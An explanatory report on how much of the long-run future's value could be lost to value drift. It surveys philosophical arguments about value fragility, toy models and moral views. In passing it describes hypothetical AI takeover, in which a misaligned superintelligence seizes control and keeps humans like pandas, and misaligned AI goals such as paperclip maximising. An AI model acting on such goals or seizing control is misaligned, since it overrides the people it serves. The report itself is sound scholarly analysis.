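# Evidence for large long-run losses from value drift

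## What an estimate of loss from value drift claims

Value drift is change over time in the values that guide a society or its successors. It can result from chance, influence, selection or honest reflection. The term covers both good and bad changes. For example, since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that accepted some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Most people now reject all three, and few regret this drift.

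Some writers on the long-run future nevertheless expect values to drift so far, and for so long, that civilisation will end up worth a small part of what it could have been worth. The economist Robin Hanson gives a simple version of this worry in *On Value Drift*. He argues that values have changed throughout history in what looks like a random walk, where each change starts from wherever the last one ended and nothing pulls values back. He therefore sees no obvious limit to how far future values could move from today's. He also expects the pace to rise, because values tend to change about as fast as everything else in society. On his account, how much this should trouble a person depends on how heavily she discounts the future and how quickly she stops caring about other people's values as they get further from her own.

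### One way to lose a future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a case, which he admits is highly speculative, in which digital minds become most of the world's population and make most of its decisions. These minds are software capable of running an economy and a government. They can copy themselves easily, and others can modify them to suit their tasks. Under uncontrolled competition, minds that focus longer, enjoy work more or dread underperforming more would spread, and traits that do not help would disappear.

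No single step in this process need look like a disaster. Each generation of minds is a bit better at its job than the last. But the population's goals shift along the way, and the minds may eventually take the world somewhere that almost no one at the start would have picked. In the most extreme version, which Assadi credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the minds may lose conscious experience if it doesn't help them compete economically. The result would be a rich and technically brilliant civilisation in which nobody experiences anything. Anyone who thinks all value depends on experience should consider it no more valuable than an empty planet.

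### Terms that overlap with drift

The digital-minds story is a case of *value erosion*, the loss of what is valuable because competition favours those who give it up. Assadi reports that Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term. Value drift is broader, since values can also change by accident or improve.

Assadi's term *evolutionary future* means a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future may be good or bad. His historical example is farming, which spread because it fed larger populations, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the foragers they displaced.

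*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or shares of power stop changing for a very long time. In one sense, it is the opposite of drift. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* is about whether values will keep changing indefinitely, or whether superior intelligence and central control will let someone make them permanent. But lock-in can also follow drift. If values drift for a thousand years and then lock in, the changes become permanent. Locking them in first would prevent the drift but also preserve any flaws they already had.

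Losing value is also different from going extinct, because a civilisation can lose nearly all its value while people are still alive in it. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes over, creates a future of almost no value and keeps humans around much as humans keep giant pandas. Conversely, Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the human species could disappear without catastrophe if its successors had the properties that made humans matter morally, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience.

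Hanson counts AI misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people behind it wanted, as one more case of drift. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants would not be aligned with us even without AI, because human cultures change easily and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He grants that AI descendants would differ in coming from metal and mathematics instead of parenting. He also grants that the usual takeover story assumes much faster change, which he thinks is implausible, and that a single AI that seizes everything is less likely than a whole changed world to respect the property of obsolete humans.

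This argument shows that misalignment resembles other value drift in kind, but gives little evidence that the changes in values would be similar in size. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) replies that human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, and that AI systems need not share them. If so, a misaligned AI could end up much further from present values than any human culture would. Hanson still seems right to count misalignment as drift when misaligned systems come to guide society, because the values guiding society have then changed. A warehouse robot that games its performance score is misaligned but doesn't change those values. Drift can also happen without misalignment, if AI systems do exactly what their users ask and the users' own values change.

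### The scale from extinction to the best feasible future

To claim that most of the future's value will be lost to drift, one needs a way to measure futures. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set two points on a scale, with extinction that leaves no morally valuable successor at 0 and the *best feasible future* at 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is roughly the best of ten thousand ways history might turn out, though not necessarily the best imaginable.

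Gambles define the values between 0 and 1. A future has the value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of near-term extinction. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between the two.

Low estimates are much stronger claims than they look. Anyone who says a drifted future would be worth 0.05 is committed to preferring a lottery with a 6% chance of the best feasible future, and a 94% chance that everybody dies and nothing of value replaces them, to the certainty of the drifted future. Many people would refuse that lottery if the drifted world were peaceful and its inhabitants happy, which means they value that world at more than 0.05. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their low ratings are not intuitively obvious, since those ratings imply preferring a 60–40 gamble on extinction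 to many futures that seem wonderful.

A future can get a low number without being miserable, because the best feasible future may be enormously better. Moral views differ a lot on how many futures come close to the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if few do by its standards, and *easygoing* if many do.

The scale works only for moral views on which every pair of prospects can be compared and the comparisons obey the standard expected utility axioms of transitivity, continuity and independence. A view can meet these conditions without being consequentialist, but not if it holds that some futures cannot be compared. The scale also assumes that the best feasible future is better than extinction. Greaves notes that some views, especially those giving strong priority to preventing suffering, may not treat early extinction as bad. On such views there may be no interval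 between 0 (extinction) and 1 (the best feasible future). On other views, futures worse than extinction get negative numbers.

### Four claims

An estimate that most of the future's value will be lost to drift depends on four things all being true. This four-part division is new to this report.

1. **Change.** Many future agents come to hold values far from the *reference standard*, meaning the values by which someone judges the future.
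2. **Control.** Those values decide how most resources are used.
3. **Persistence.** Nothing corrects them.
4. **Loss.** The result is worth much less than the future would otherwise have been.

Hanson's random walk is mainly an argument for the first. It is also partly an argument for control, because he treats what happens in a region of space and time as the joint product of what the agents there want, how much power each has, and what the physical world allows. Power can shift without anyone changing their mind. If people with one set of values grow rich and the rest do not, the values that shape society have drifted.

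The physical and economic constraints are harder to account for. Garfinkel doubts that drifting values have been a main driver of long-run change. He argues that foragers weren't led to farming by becoming less egalitarian or more relaxed about disease; to a significant degree, their values changed after technology and economics did. If the future works the same way, a terrible outcome could coincide with very strange values without being caused by them. An estimate of loss from drift has to rule out that possibility, a step that is easy to forget.

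A loss can persist even while values keep changing. If values follow a random walk that never moves back toward the reference standard, the loss goes uncorrected, just as it does under lock-in. A loss can also count as persistent when there is a small chance of recovery. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of eventual overthrow, and argues that its arrival should still count as an existential catastrophe. Simple arithmetic supports her argument. If the regime's future is worth 0.05 and a future with recovery is worth 0.15, the chance of overthrow raises the expected value only from 0.05 to 0.051.

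She also gives an opposite case, which shows that a vast loss without persistence is possible in principle. A sadist creates such an astronomical number of tortured people this century that the harm rivals extinction, but everything is back to normal by 2200. She calls the case unrealistic, and it hardly matters for drift, because a civilisation with a very long future loses little from a few centuries that are bad in ordinary ways.

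The loss claim can be false even when the other three are true. Someone with an easygoing view might find a civilisation's values bizarre but still rate it at 0.8 because its members are free and happy.

### Whose values set the standard

The reference standard for judging the future could be present values, the values that present people would hold after long reflection, or a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks. The choice can change the size of the loss or turn it into a gain.

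Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the case of future societies that come to regard digital beings as full moral equals and give them the vote. Because digital populations grow faster, they soon hold most of the voting power and control most of how society runs. Two people could agree on every fact about this outcome and still value it very differently. One who thinks there is something distinctively important about human values may conclude that almost everything worthwhile has gone, and put the result at 0.05. Another who thinks digital minds matter as much as human ones may see the end of a great injustice and put it at 0.6. These numbers are only illustrations.

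Even "present values" are not a single standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways the world already looks catastrophic to different people today. According to most religious views, most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. People who already share one of these outlooks would consider drift toward it progress, but others could see it as decay.

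There is some reason for caution about measuring loss by today's values. A slaveholding society that judged the future by its own values would have counted abolition as a loss, though nearly everyone now living considers it moral progress. Present values may contain errors as bad as the acceptance of slavery, in which case drift away from them could be the best thing that happens. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry both that values might lose all connection to anything human and become worthless, and that society might preserve the outlook of the early twenty-first century and miss what it would have learned from further reflection.

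Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a broader objection in *Democratising Risk*. Researchers commonly define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential or the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Applying either definition requires deciding what is valuable, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has made that decision on behalf of everyone else. They find three commitments in the field's best-known work: total utilitarianism (more total wellbeing is always better), transhumanism (exploring posthuman ways of living has value), and a strong form of longtermism in which effects on the far future can outweigh present lives.

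Cremer and Kemp's best example comes from Bostrom's early definition, which treats failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. That definition puts a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major new technology in the same category as near-term extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably find that absurd. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. They think more abstract definitions don't solve the problem, because a writer who leaves "potential" undefined still has to decide what it means when choosing which risks to worry about, and readers can no longer see that decision. They recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are good.

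This objection applies more strongly to claims about drift than to claims about extinction. Two people with no moral views in common can agree on whether humans have died out, but they need a shared standard to agree on whether drift has destroyed most of the future's value. So one can follow the recommendation only in part, because once somebody names a standard, change, control and persistence are more or less factual questions, but loss never becomes one. Descriptive definitions, such as Assadi's "evolutionary future", help a bit, though Greaves warns that people who write such definitions rely on their own moral and factual beliefs to decide which cases to include.

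An estimate of loss can't be right or wrong until it states the standard by which it measures loss. Two estimates may differ tenfold only because they rest on different moral views. None of this shows that the estimates are too high.

### Shortfall and attributable loss

The other thing a figure needs is a comparison. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a useful way of picturing this. Draw the value of humanity at each moment as a curve running from now to the end of its history. The area under the curve is the total value of the future:

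*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t*

Here *v*(*t*) is the value at time *t*, and τ is the time at which humanity's future ends. If some action or event alters the course of history, it produces a second curve, and the value of the alteration is the area between the two. (The method assumes that one can assign value to particular times and add it up, so it does not suit every moral view. Ord's own example of a bad fit is a view that cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.)

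For drift there are three curves to keep track of: the best feasible future, the future without the drift, and the future with it. The *shortfall* is the gap between the first and the last, whatever caused it. The *attributable loss* is the gap between the second and the last. On the 0-to-1 scale:

shortfall = 1 − *V*(with drift)

attributable loss = *V*(without drift) − *V*(with drift)

Suppose that the best possible future is worth 1, and that the future is worth 0.15 without drift and 0.05 with it. The shortfall with drift is 0.95, but drift causes only 0.10 of it. The other 0.85 would be missing even without drift, perhaps because people would settle too little of space or organise society badly under the values they already had. Preventing the drift entirely would recover about a tenth of the shortfall.

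On the same numbers, drift also destroys two-thirds of what the future would have been worth without it. A headline such as "most of the future's value is lost to drift" could mean this, or it could mean that drift is the main reason the future falls short of its best, which is false on these numbers.

Many of the large published figures measure how far a future falls short of the best feasible one, whether or not values drift. Moorhouse and MacAskill have a toy model in which nobody's values change and the value of the future is the product of several random factors. The average is around 0.03, or about 0.06 after rescaling so that the model's best feasible future counts as 1. They also calculate that, if value grows in proportion to the resources used, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future.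 That society could have flawless values, so it would be a mistake to cite either result as an estimate of loss from drift.

Forethought gives an example that does use a baseline, though the harm in it comes from lock-in. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. If *K* is the value of a surviving future without that government, the expected value is 0.99*K* without the government and 0.95*K* with it. The government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04*K*, whether *K* is tiny or close to 1, the value of a perfect future.

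The loss from drift has to be measured against a future in which the drift does not occur, rather than against what people expected beforehand. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's prior expected value, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. Suppose people already think drift is 80% likely. With the values above, the future's expected value is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.07. When the drift happens, expected value falls to 0.05, a drop of 29%, which is too small to count as a catastrophe under either threshold. Greaves herself notes that a bad outcome that was nearly certain all along is close to being the status quo. Since Hanson and others think that drift happens by default, measuring against prior expectations would make their worry look small only because they were confident of it.

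The size of the loss also depends on when other changes would have happened. If an AI takeover replaces human values this century, but ordinary cultural change would have made civilisation equally worthless a thousand years later, then the loss from the takeover is only the value of those thousand years. That may be a large loss by normal standards but almost nothing compared with the value of the whole future.

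An estimate also needs a definition of "without the drift." Drift includes changes that people reach by reflection, so removing all of it would freeze present values, including any mistakes. That future might be worth 0.04, and a drifted future worth 0.05 would then be a gain of 0.01. If people instead kept reflecting but competition stopped selecting among their values, the future might be worth 0.5, and the same drifted future would be a loss of 0.45.

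## Philosophical arguments that most value would be lost

Uncorrected value drift would destroy most of the future's value only if a civilisation with different values would be worth much less than it could have been. The arguments that it would be worth much less are almost entirely philosophical. The best known are a 2009 essay on how little it might take to ruin a future and a 2025 series on how few futures come close to the best feasible one.

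### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it are derived reliably and in detail from human morals and the standards humans use to revise them. He argues that human values have many dimensions, and that losing just one could make the whole future worthless.

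For example, a civilisation that kept every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single superb experience for ever. One that stopped caring about contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, which are simulations that feel like real lives. One that stopped caring about consciousness might build something that looks like flourishing but has nobody to enjoy it. Yudkowsky thinks more than one such change would destroy the future's value on its own, though not every change would.

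In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out the closest thing he has found to a formal argument that most value would be lost. It starts from *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds roughly that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for the measure. The argument compares the right ranking of outcomes with a slightly wrong one. The two mostly agree about the outcomes people normally choose between, so someone who follows the wrong one does fine. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger space of outcomes and picks whichever the wrong ranking puts first. If the rankings no longer agree at that extreme, a top place in the wrong one is no evidence of a high place in the right one. The agent may as well have picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing.

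The argument's weak point is its conditional premise. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the rankings diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific kinds of slight difference. Deleting boredom changes only one item on a list of values, but it removes that item entirely. It's much less obvious that a person who cares 5% less about novelty than her neighbour would build a worthless world.

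Simple algebra supports this doubt. Let *U* measure everything a person values, fully spelled out, and suppose that a ruler maximises *W* + *U*, where *W* is some alien goal. The future the ruler picks must score at least as high on *W* + *U* as the future that is best for *U* alone, so it can fall short on *U* by at most the amount it gains on *W*. If that gain is small on the scale of *U*, the result is good. *On the fragility of values* concludes from a similar argument that values are reasonably robust once fully specified, and that the fragile part is specifying them. A reply adds that a world can produce a lot of something without anybody maximising it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

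A society may lose little by adopting strange new concerns if it still cares a great deal about the old ones. If it drops an old concern completely, it may lose nearly everything, but only if somebody then optimises hard for what remains. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, includes this condition in his definition of fragility. He calls value fragile if slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. A society whose thousands of factions keep obstructing each other might never optimise that hard.

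### Fragility between humans

Hanson expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours with or without AI. According to Carlsmith, he objects that people who worry about AI treat it as an outsider and want too much control over the values that steer the future. If alien values make AI systems unfit to run the future, why aren't future humans also unfit by default?

Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks fragility makes this question harder to escape. Under extremal Goodhart, as he states it, optimising for one set of values could ruin the outcome by the standards of another, even if the two differ only slightly. He has friends who see nothing wrong with experience machines, or with repeating the best experience for ever. If they still thought so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards getting their way would destroy nearly all value.

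He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. People in both groups have the same kinds of brains and often belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could quarrel over which kind of pleasure to fill it with.

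Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI values go wrong seems to apply to value drift too. He argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects values. An AI system that behaves well in familiar cases could therefore end up wanting almost anything once it reflects on its goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to people.

The obvious answer is that humans start out much more alike and would converge if they reflected. Carlsmith grants that humans probably differ less from each other than from AIs, but asks how much less is enough. He calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else with the future, and even her own later self, since reading a book or falling in love might permanently change her.

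Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that turns it into paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. To avoid the absurd conclusion, one has to weaken a premise or add evidence about how far human values converge. Carlsmith also suggests that if extremal Goodhart turns out not to apply to the differences between humans, that is a clue about how strongly it applies to various kinds of AI.

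This partly vindicates Hanson. To use fragility against AI systems alone, one needs a further claim about how different their values would be, such as Garfinkel's claim that human biology creates strong biases that AIs need not share. But the argument doesn't justify being relaxed about drift, since one could just as well respond by worrying more about humans.

It also makes fragility hard to use for estimating losses from drift. If fragility is so strong that each person's ideal future is worthless by anyone else's standards, people today share no set of values whose loss would be a disaster for everyone. If it is weak enough for most living people's ideal futures to be good by each other's standards, a few generations of ordinary cultural change may not destroy much value either. The argument works best for changes much larger than the differences between people alive today.

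### Flaws that nobody notices

A future could also lose most of its value without an all-powerful optimiser and without anyone complaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case for this with historical examples. Slavery and the subjugation of women persisted because of what people believed, rather than because societies lacked the resources to do without them, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. The present may be similar. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering farming causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

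They then describe what they call *common-sense utopia*, a future that would delight most people. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

This world might still be far too small. If happy lives add value wherever they occur, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system, and nobody in the solar system would notice anything missing. Or the society might own its digital workers, who enjoy their work but could have had much better lives. Or it might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

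Its theory of wellbeing might also be wrong. Today, people who think only conscious experience matters and people who think friendship and knowledge matter in themselves mostly agree about how to help someone, because health, money and education are good on both views. With enough technology, they could disagree completely. The first group might want to build minds in permanent bliss with no friends and nothing to learn, and the second would regard a universe of such minds as an almost total loss.

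Attitudes to time can cause equally large losses. Suppose a society can make the year 2100 better by some amount, but doing so would make every year from 2300 onwards worse by half that amount. If it discounts each successive year by 2%, the entire future loss counts for less than half the gain, so it goes ahead. Without discounting, the loss over a million years is about 500,000 times the gain.

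These flaws cannot all count against the same future, because each depends on a moral view and the views conflict. On some environmentalist views, settling the stars would waste almost all potential value, while on other views leaving them unsettled would. A long list of possible catastrophes therefore shows that people with different views will judge the future very differently, but it doesn't yet show that a person with one settled view should expect to be disappointed. To conclude that, she needs to know how many questions society will get wrong by her standard and how much value each mistake would lose.

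### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that mistakes can lose much of a future's value because that value is the product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. In their example, the factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the score of 0.03 reduces the product to 0.021.

Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the product averages (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The median future scores about 0.009, one at the 75th centile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th centile scores about 0.48.

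In the model, the best feasible future is the 99.9th centile, where the product is 0.48. Dividing by that, so that this future counts as 1, raises the mean to about 0.065. But the essay defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th centile, where the product is about 0.64. Dividing by 0.64 gives a mean of about 0.05, so the average future in the model misses roughly 95% of the value of the best feasible one.

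None of these numbers comes from data, so it's worth seeing what happens when the assumptions change:

| How the five factors behave | Mean | 99.9th centile | Mean as a share of the 99.9th centile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.065 |
| Perfectly correlated, from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.17 |
| Independent, from 0.5 to 1, multiplied | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
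| Independent, from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

If the five factors are perfectly correlated, they all equal the same random number *u*, and the mean of *u*⁵ is 1/6. This would be roughly the case if a society that reasons well about one moral question tends to reason well about the rest. If no single failure can remove more than half of a future's value, each factor lies between 0.5 and 1, and the mean for independent factors is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24.

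The low figure therefore comes from three choices: multiplying the factors, making them independent, and letting each fall almost to zero. The number of factors also matters, since two independent factors give a mean of 0.25 and ten give 0.001. The model explains well how a civilisation could do well on most things and still be worth little. But it doesn't establish how likely that is, because different inputs can give almost any answer. The vaguer conclusion that an average future falls well short of the best is better supported, since even the highest result from the multiplied versions is only a third.

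Another objection is that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to a negative number. If one factor, say the balance of happiness over suffering, ran from −1 to 1, the mean would be exactly zero. If two factors did, two terrible scores would wrongly multiply to a good one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, replies that his subject is generally how to make good futures better. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. Leaving out negative futures makes the model too optimistic, if anything. But an estimate of the average value of survival needs to include them, since a small chance of something horrific could outweigh everything else.

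A low average also limits the loss that drift can cause, because drift can destroy most of the value of the best feasible future only if the world would otherwise have come fairly close to achieving that value.

### Easygoing views and their problems

People who think a common-sense utopia would be close to ideal will deny that value works like this, and ordinary intuition supports them. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply, in part, that people often think one more improvement would make their lives nearly as good as possible, then get it and want something else. The same habit could make a merely good future look almost perfect to us now. This is a fair reason for caution but not much evidence, because wanting more after an improvement doesn't show that the improvement was a small part of what was available.

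Moorhouse and MacAskill reply mainly by trying to construct a plausible easygoing view and looking for problems with it. On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to resources, so a second galaxy of flourishing adds as much as the first. A future worth more than 0.5 must then use most of the resources within reach. They also think that value per unit of resources is *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than all the others, so the future must use those resources extremely well too.

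Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have this kind of distribution, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that he was probably exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests intensity rises steeply among a person's most intense experiences, but it is weak evidence about how much value different kinds of future mind could get out of a star.

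They add that being unsure about fat tails is enough to make the *expected* distribution fat-tailed. Whether this helps their argument depends on which value one holds fixed. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the best use of resources is twice as good as an ordinary use, and a 10% chance that it's 1,000 times as good. If the ordinary use counts as 1, the best use has an expected value of about 102, which makes the ordinary use look almost worthless. But if the best use counts as 1 in both cases, the ordinary use has an expected value of 0.45. Holding the ordinary use fixed makes sense when the uncertainty is about facts, such as how much happiness a new kind of mind could feel, but it's much harder to justify when the uncertainty is about what matters.

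Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to one solar system. This well-known implication looks fanatical, which is a reason to prefer a *bounded* view, on which value can never exceed some ceiling. A low ceiling seems to support the easygoing position, because a decent civilisation could get most of the way to it.

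If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can only move total value a tiny way along a smooth curve. Such a short stretch of the curve is nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes. But then one gamble can count as better than another even when the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some.

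Another question is how to combine good and bad. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future, *b* the amount of bad, and *f* a function that levels off towards 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. One option is to apply *f* to good and bad separately and add the results, *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*). The other is to subtract the bad from the good before applying *f*, which gives *f*(*g* − *b*).

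The function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|) illustrates the difference. If common-sense utopia around one star counts as one unit of good, its value is 0.5. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach with societies just as good, except for one star's worth of something equally bad. If goods and bads are valued separately and then combined, the civilisation's value is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so one part in 10²² removes half of all value. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. If the bads are subtracted from the goods before the function is applied, the civilisation's value is almost exactly 1.

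So a view can be easygoing only if it subtracts bads from goods first, and Moorhouse and MacAskill object to these views too. In their example, a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, for a total value of 0. Adding one solar system of common-sense utopia raises the total to 0.5. It seems very odd that so small an addition could turn a future no better than extinction into a great one. And if there is no limit to how bad things can get, views of this kind tend to favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

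This is an argument by elimination, and every candidate, including the linear view, has at least one consequence that most people would reject. Someone who finds fanaticism harder to accept than the sudden jump from 0 to 0.5 can reasonably stay easygoing. She might also trust her judgement about common-sense utopia more than any of the formulas. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that an easygoing view is surprisingly hard to write down, which is a good reason to be less confident in one but does not refute it.

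Most people will be unsure which view is right, so their answer depends on how they put the different views on one scale. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a person divides her confidence equally among three views: an unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it's worth 0.8. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on all three, the average value of common-sense utopia is 0.53.

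But that method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that humans could affect a universe over a billion times larger than previously thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's weight in any ordinary decision to less than a billionth of what it was. Under the methods they find more plausible, more is at stake on the unbounded view than on the others, which lowers the average for common-sense utopia.

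They also compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under one method, the bold plan is far worse than extinction. Under another, it is much better than the cautious plan, and under a third, the two are nearly equal. Two people with the same forecasts and the same moral doubts could therefore give very different estimates of how much value the future will lose.

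### What a low value implies for priorities

MacAskill uses a simple calculation to show why the quality of surviving futures matters. Let *S* be the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and *F* the expected value of the future if that happens. The overall expected value is *S* × *F*, which is 0.08 if *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

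The general formula for the ratio is:

*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

The ratio is 361 if *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. With *S* still at 80%, raising *F* to 50% lowers the ratio to 4, and raising *F* to 80% lowers it to 1. Someone with an easygoing view would choose a high *F* and so get a low ratio. The 36 is an illustration rather than a finding, although MacAskill says the inputs are close to his own views.

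The ratio also measures only the size of each problem. MacAskill thinks it's probably harder to make progress on improving surviving futures than on surviving, and concludes only that the two are roughly similar in priority. The shortfall, 1 − *F*, includes losses from every cause, so the calculation doesn't show how much of it would come from drift.

### Convergence and trade

The arguments so far treat the best futures as a small target and assume that people aim at it no harder than they do today. But people can sometimes hit a small target by trying to. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people might likewise reach the best futures by aiming for them.

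It would help if most people came to the right view about what makes a future good and cared enough to act on it, but the moral agreement we see today may not last. People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any goal. They may disagree once everyone has plenty and has to decide what to do with it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it.

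Moral progress is another reason for hope, since attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved a lot. But people whose values come from recent history will tend to think it went well. Forethought adds that some past progress happened because mistreated groups organised and protested. Chickens, people who don't yet exist, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. They would do less for people who don't want to know what they would think after a million years of reflection, and Forethought suspects that this is most people. Great wealth might also help, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, but so far the evidence for this is poor. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year,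 or 6% of that return.

The deeper problem comes from *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, careful thinkers may well find it, but it could be so strange that few want to act on it. If there isn't, there is less reason to expect people's considered values to converge. To converge, even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of an astronomical number of possible experiences is best.

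Full agreement may be unnecessary if people can trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. The possibility of trade is also a serious objection to the toy model, because a mistake that most people make loses little value if a few others can make up for it by giving up little in return.

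Trade works much less well between people whose values are all linear in resources, since each wants every galaxy and would use it differently from the others. The outcome then depends on how much the people with the right values own to begin with. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in *N* is altruistic, altruists would make up about 10 in *N* of those with linear preferences. With one altruist per thousand people, altruists would be 1% of that group, and not all of them would agree with each other.

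Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture many of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. On moral views that give bad things extra weight, a civilisation that used even a small fraction of its resources to carry out threats could lose most of its value. A dictatorship, a majority that bans what it doesn't understand, or uncontrolled competition could prevent good bargains altogether.

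These considerations have changed MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised this to close to 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth. He reached all of these figures by judgement. His estimate changed roughly tenfold, mainly because of philosophical argument, which suggests that anyone else's estimate of this kind should have very wide error bars.

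## Theories of whether harmful values spread and last

A civilisation with the wrong values may be worth very little, but that matters only if such values arise, gain control of most resources and keep it. Nobody can observe a civilisation for a million years, so writers on the question reason from general theories of competition, bargaining and cultural change, some of which lead to opposite conclusions.

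### A lower bound on the chance of an unchosen future

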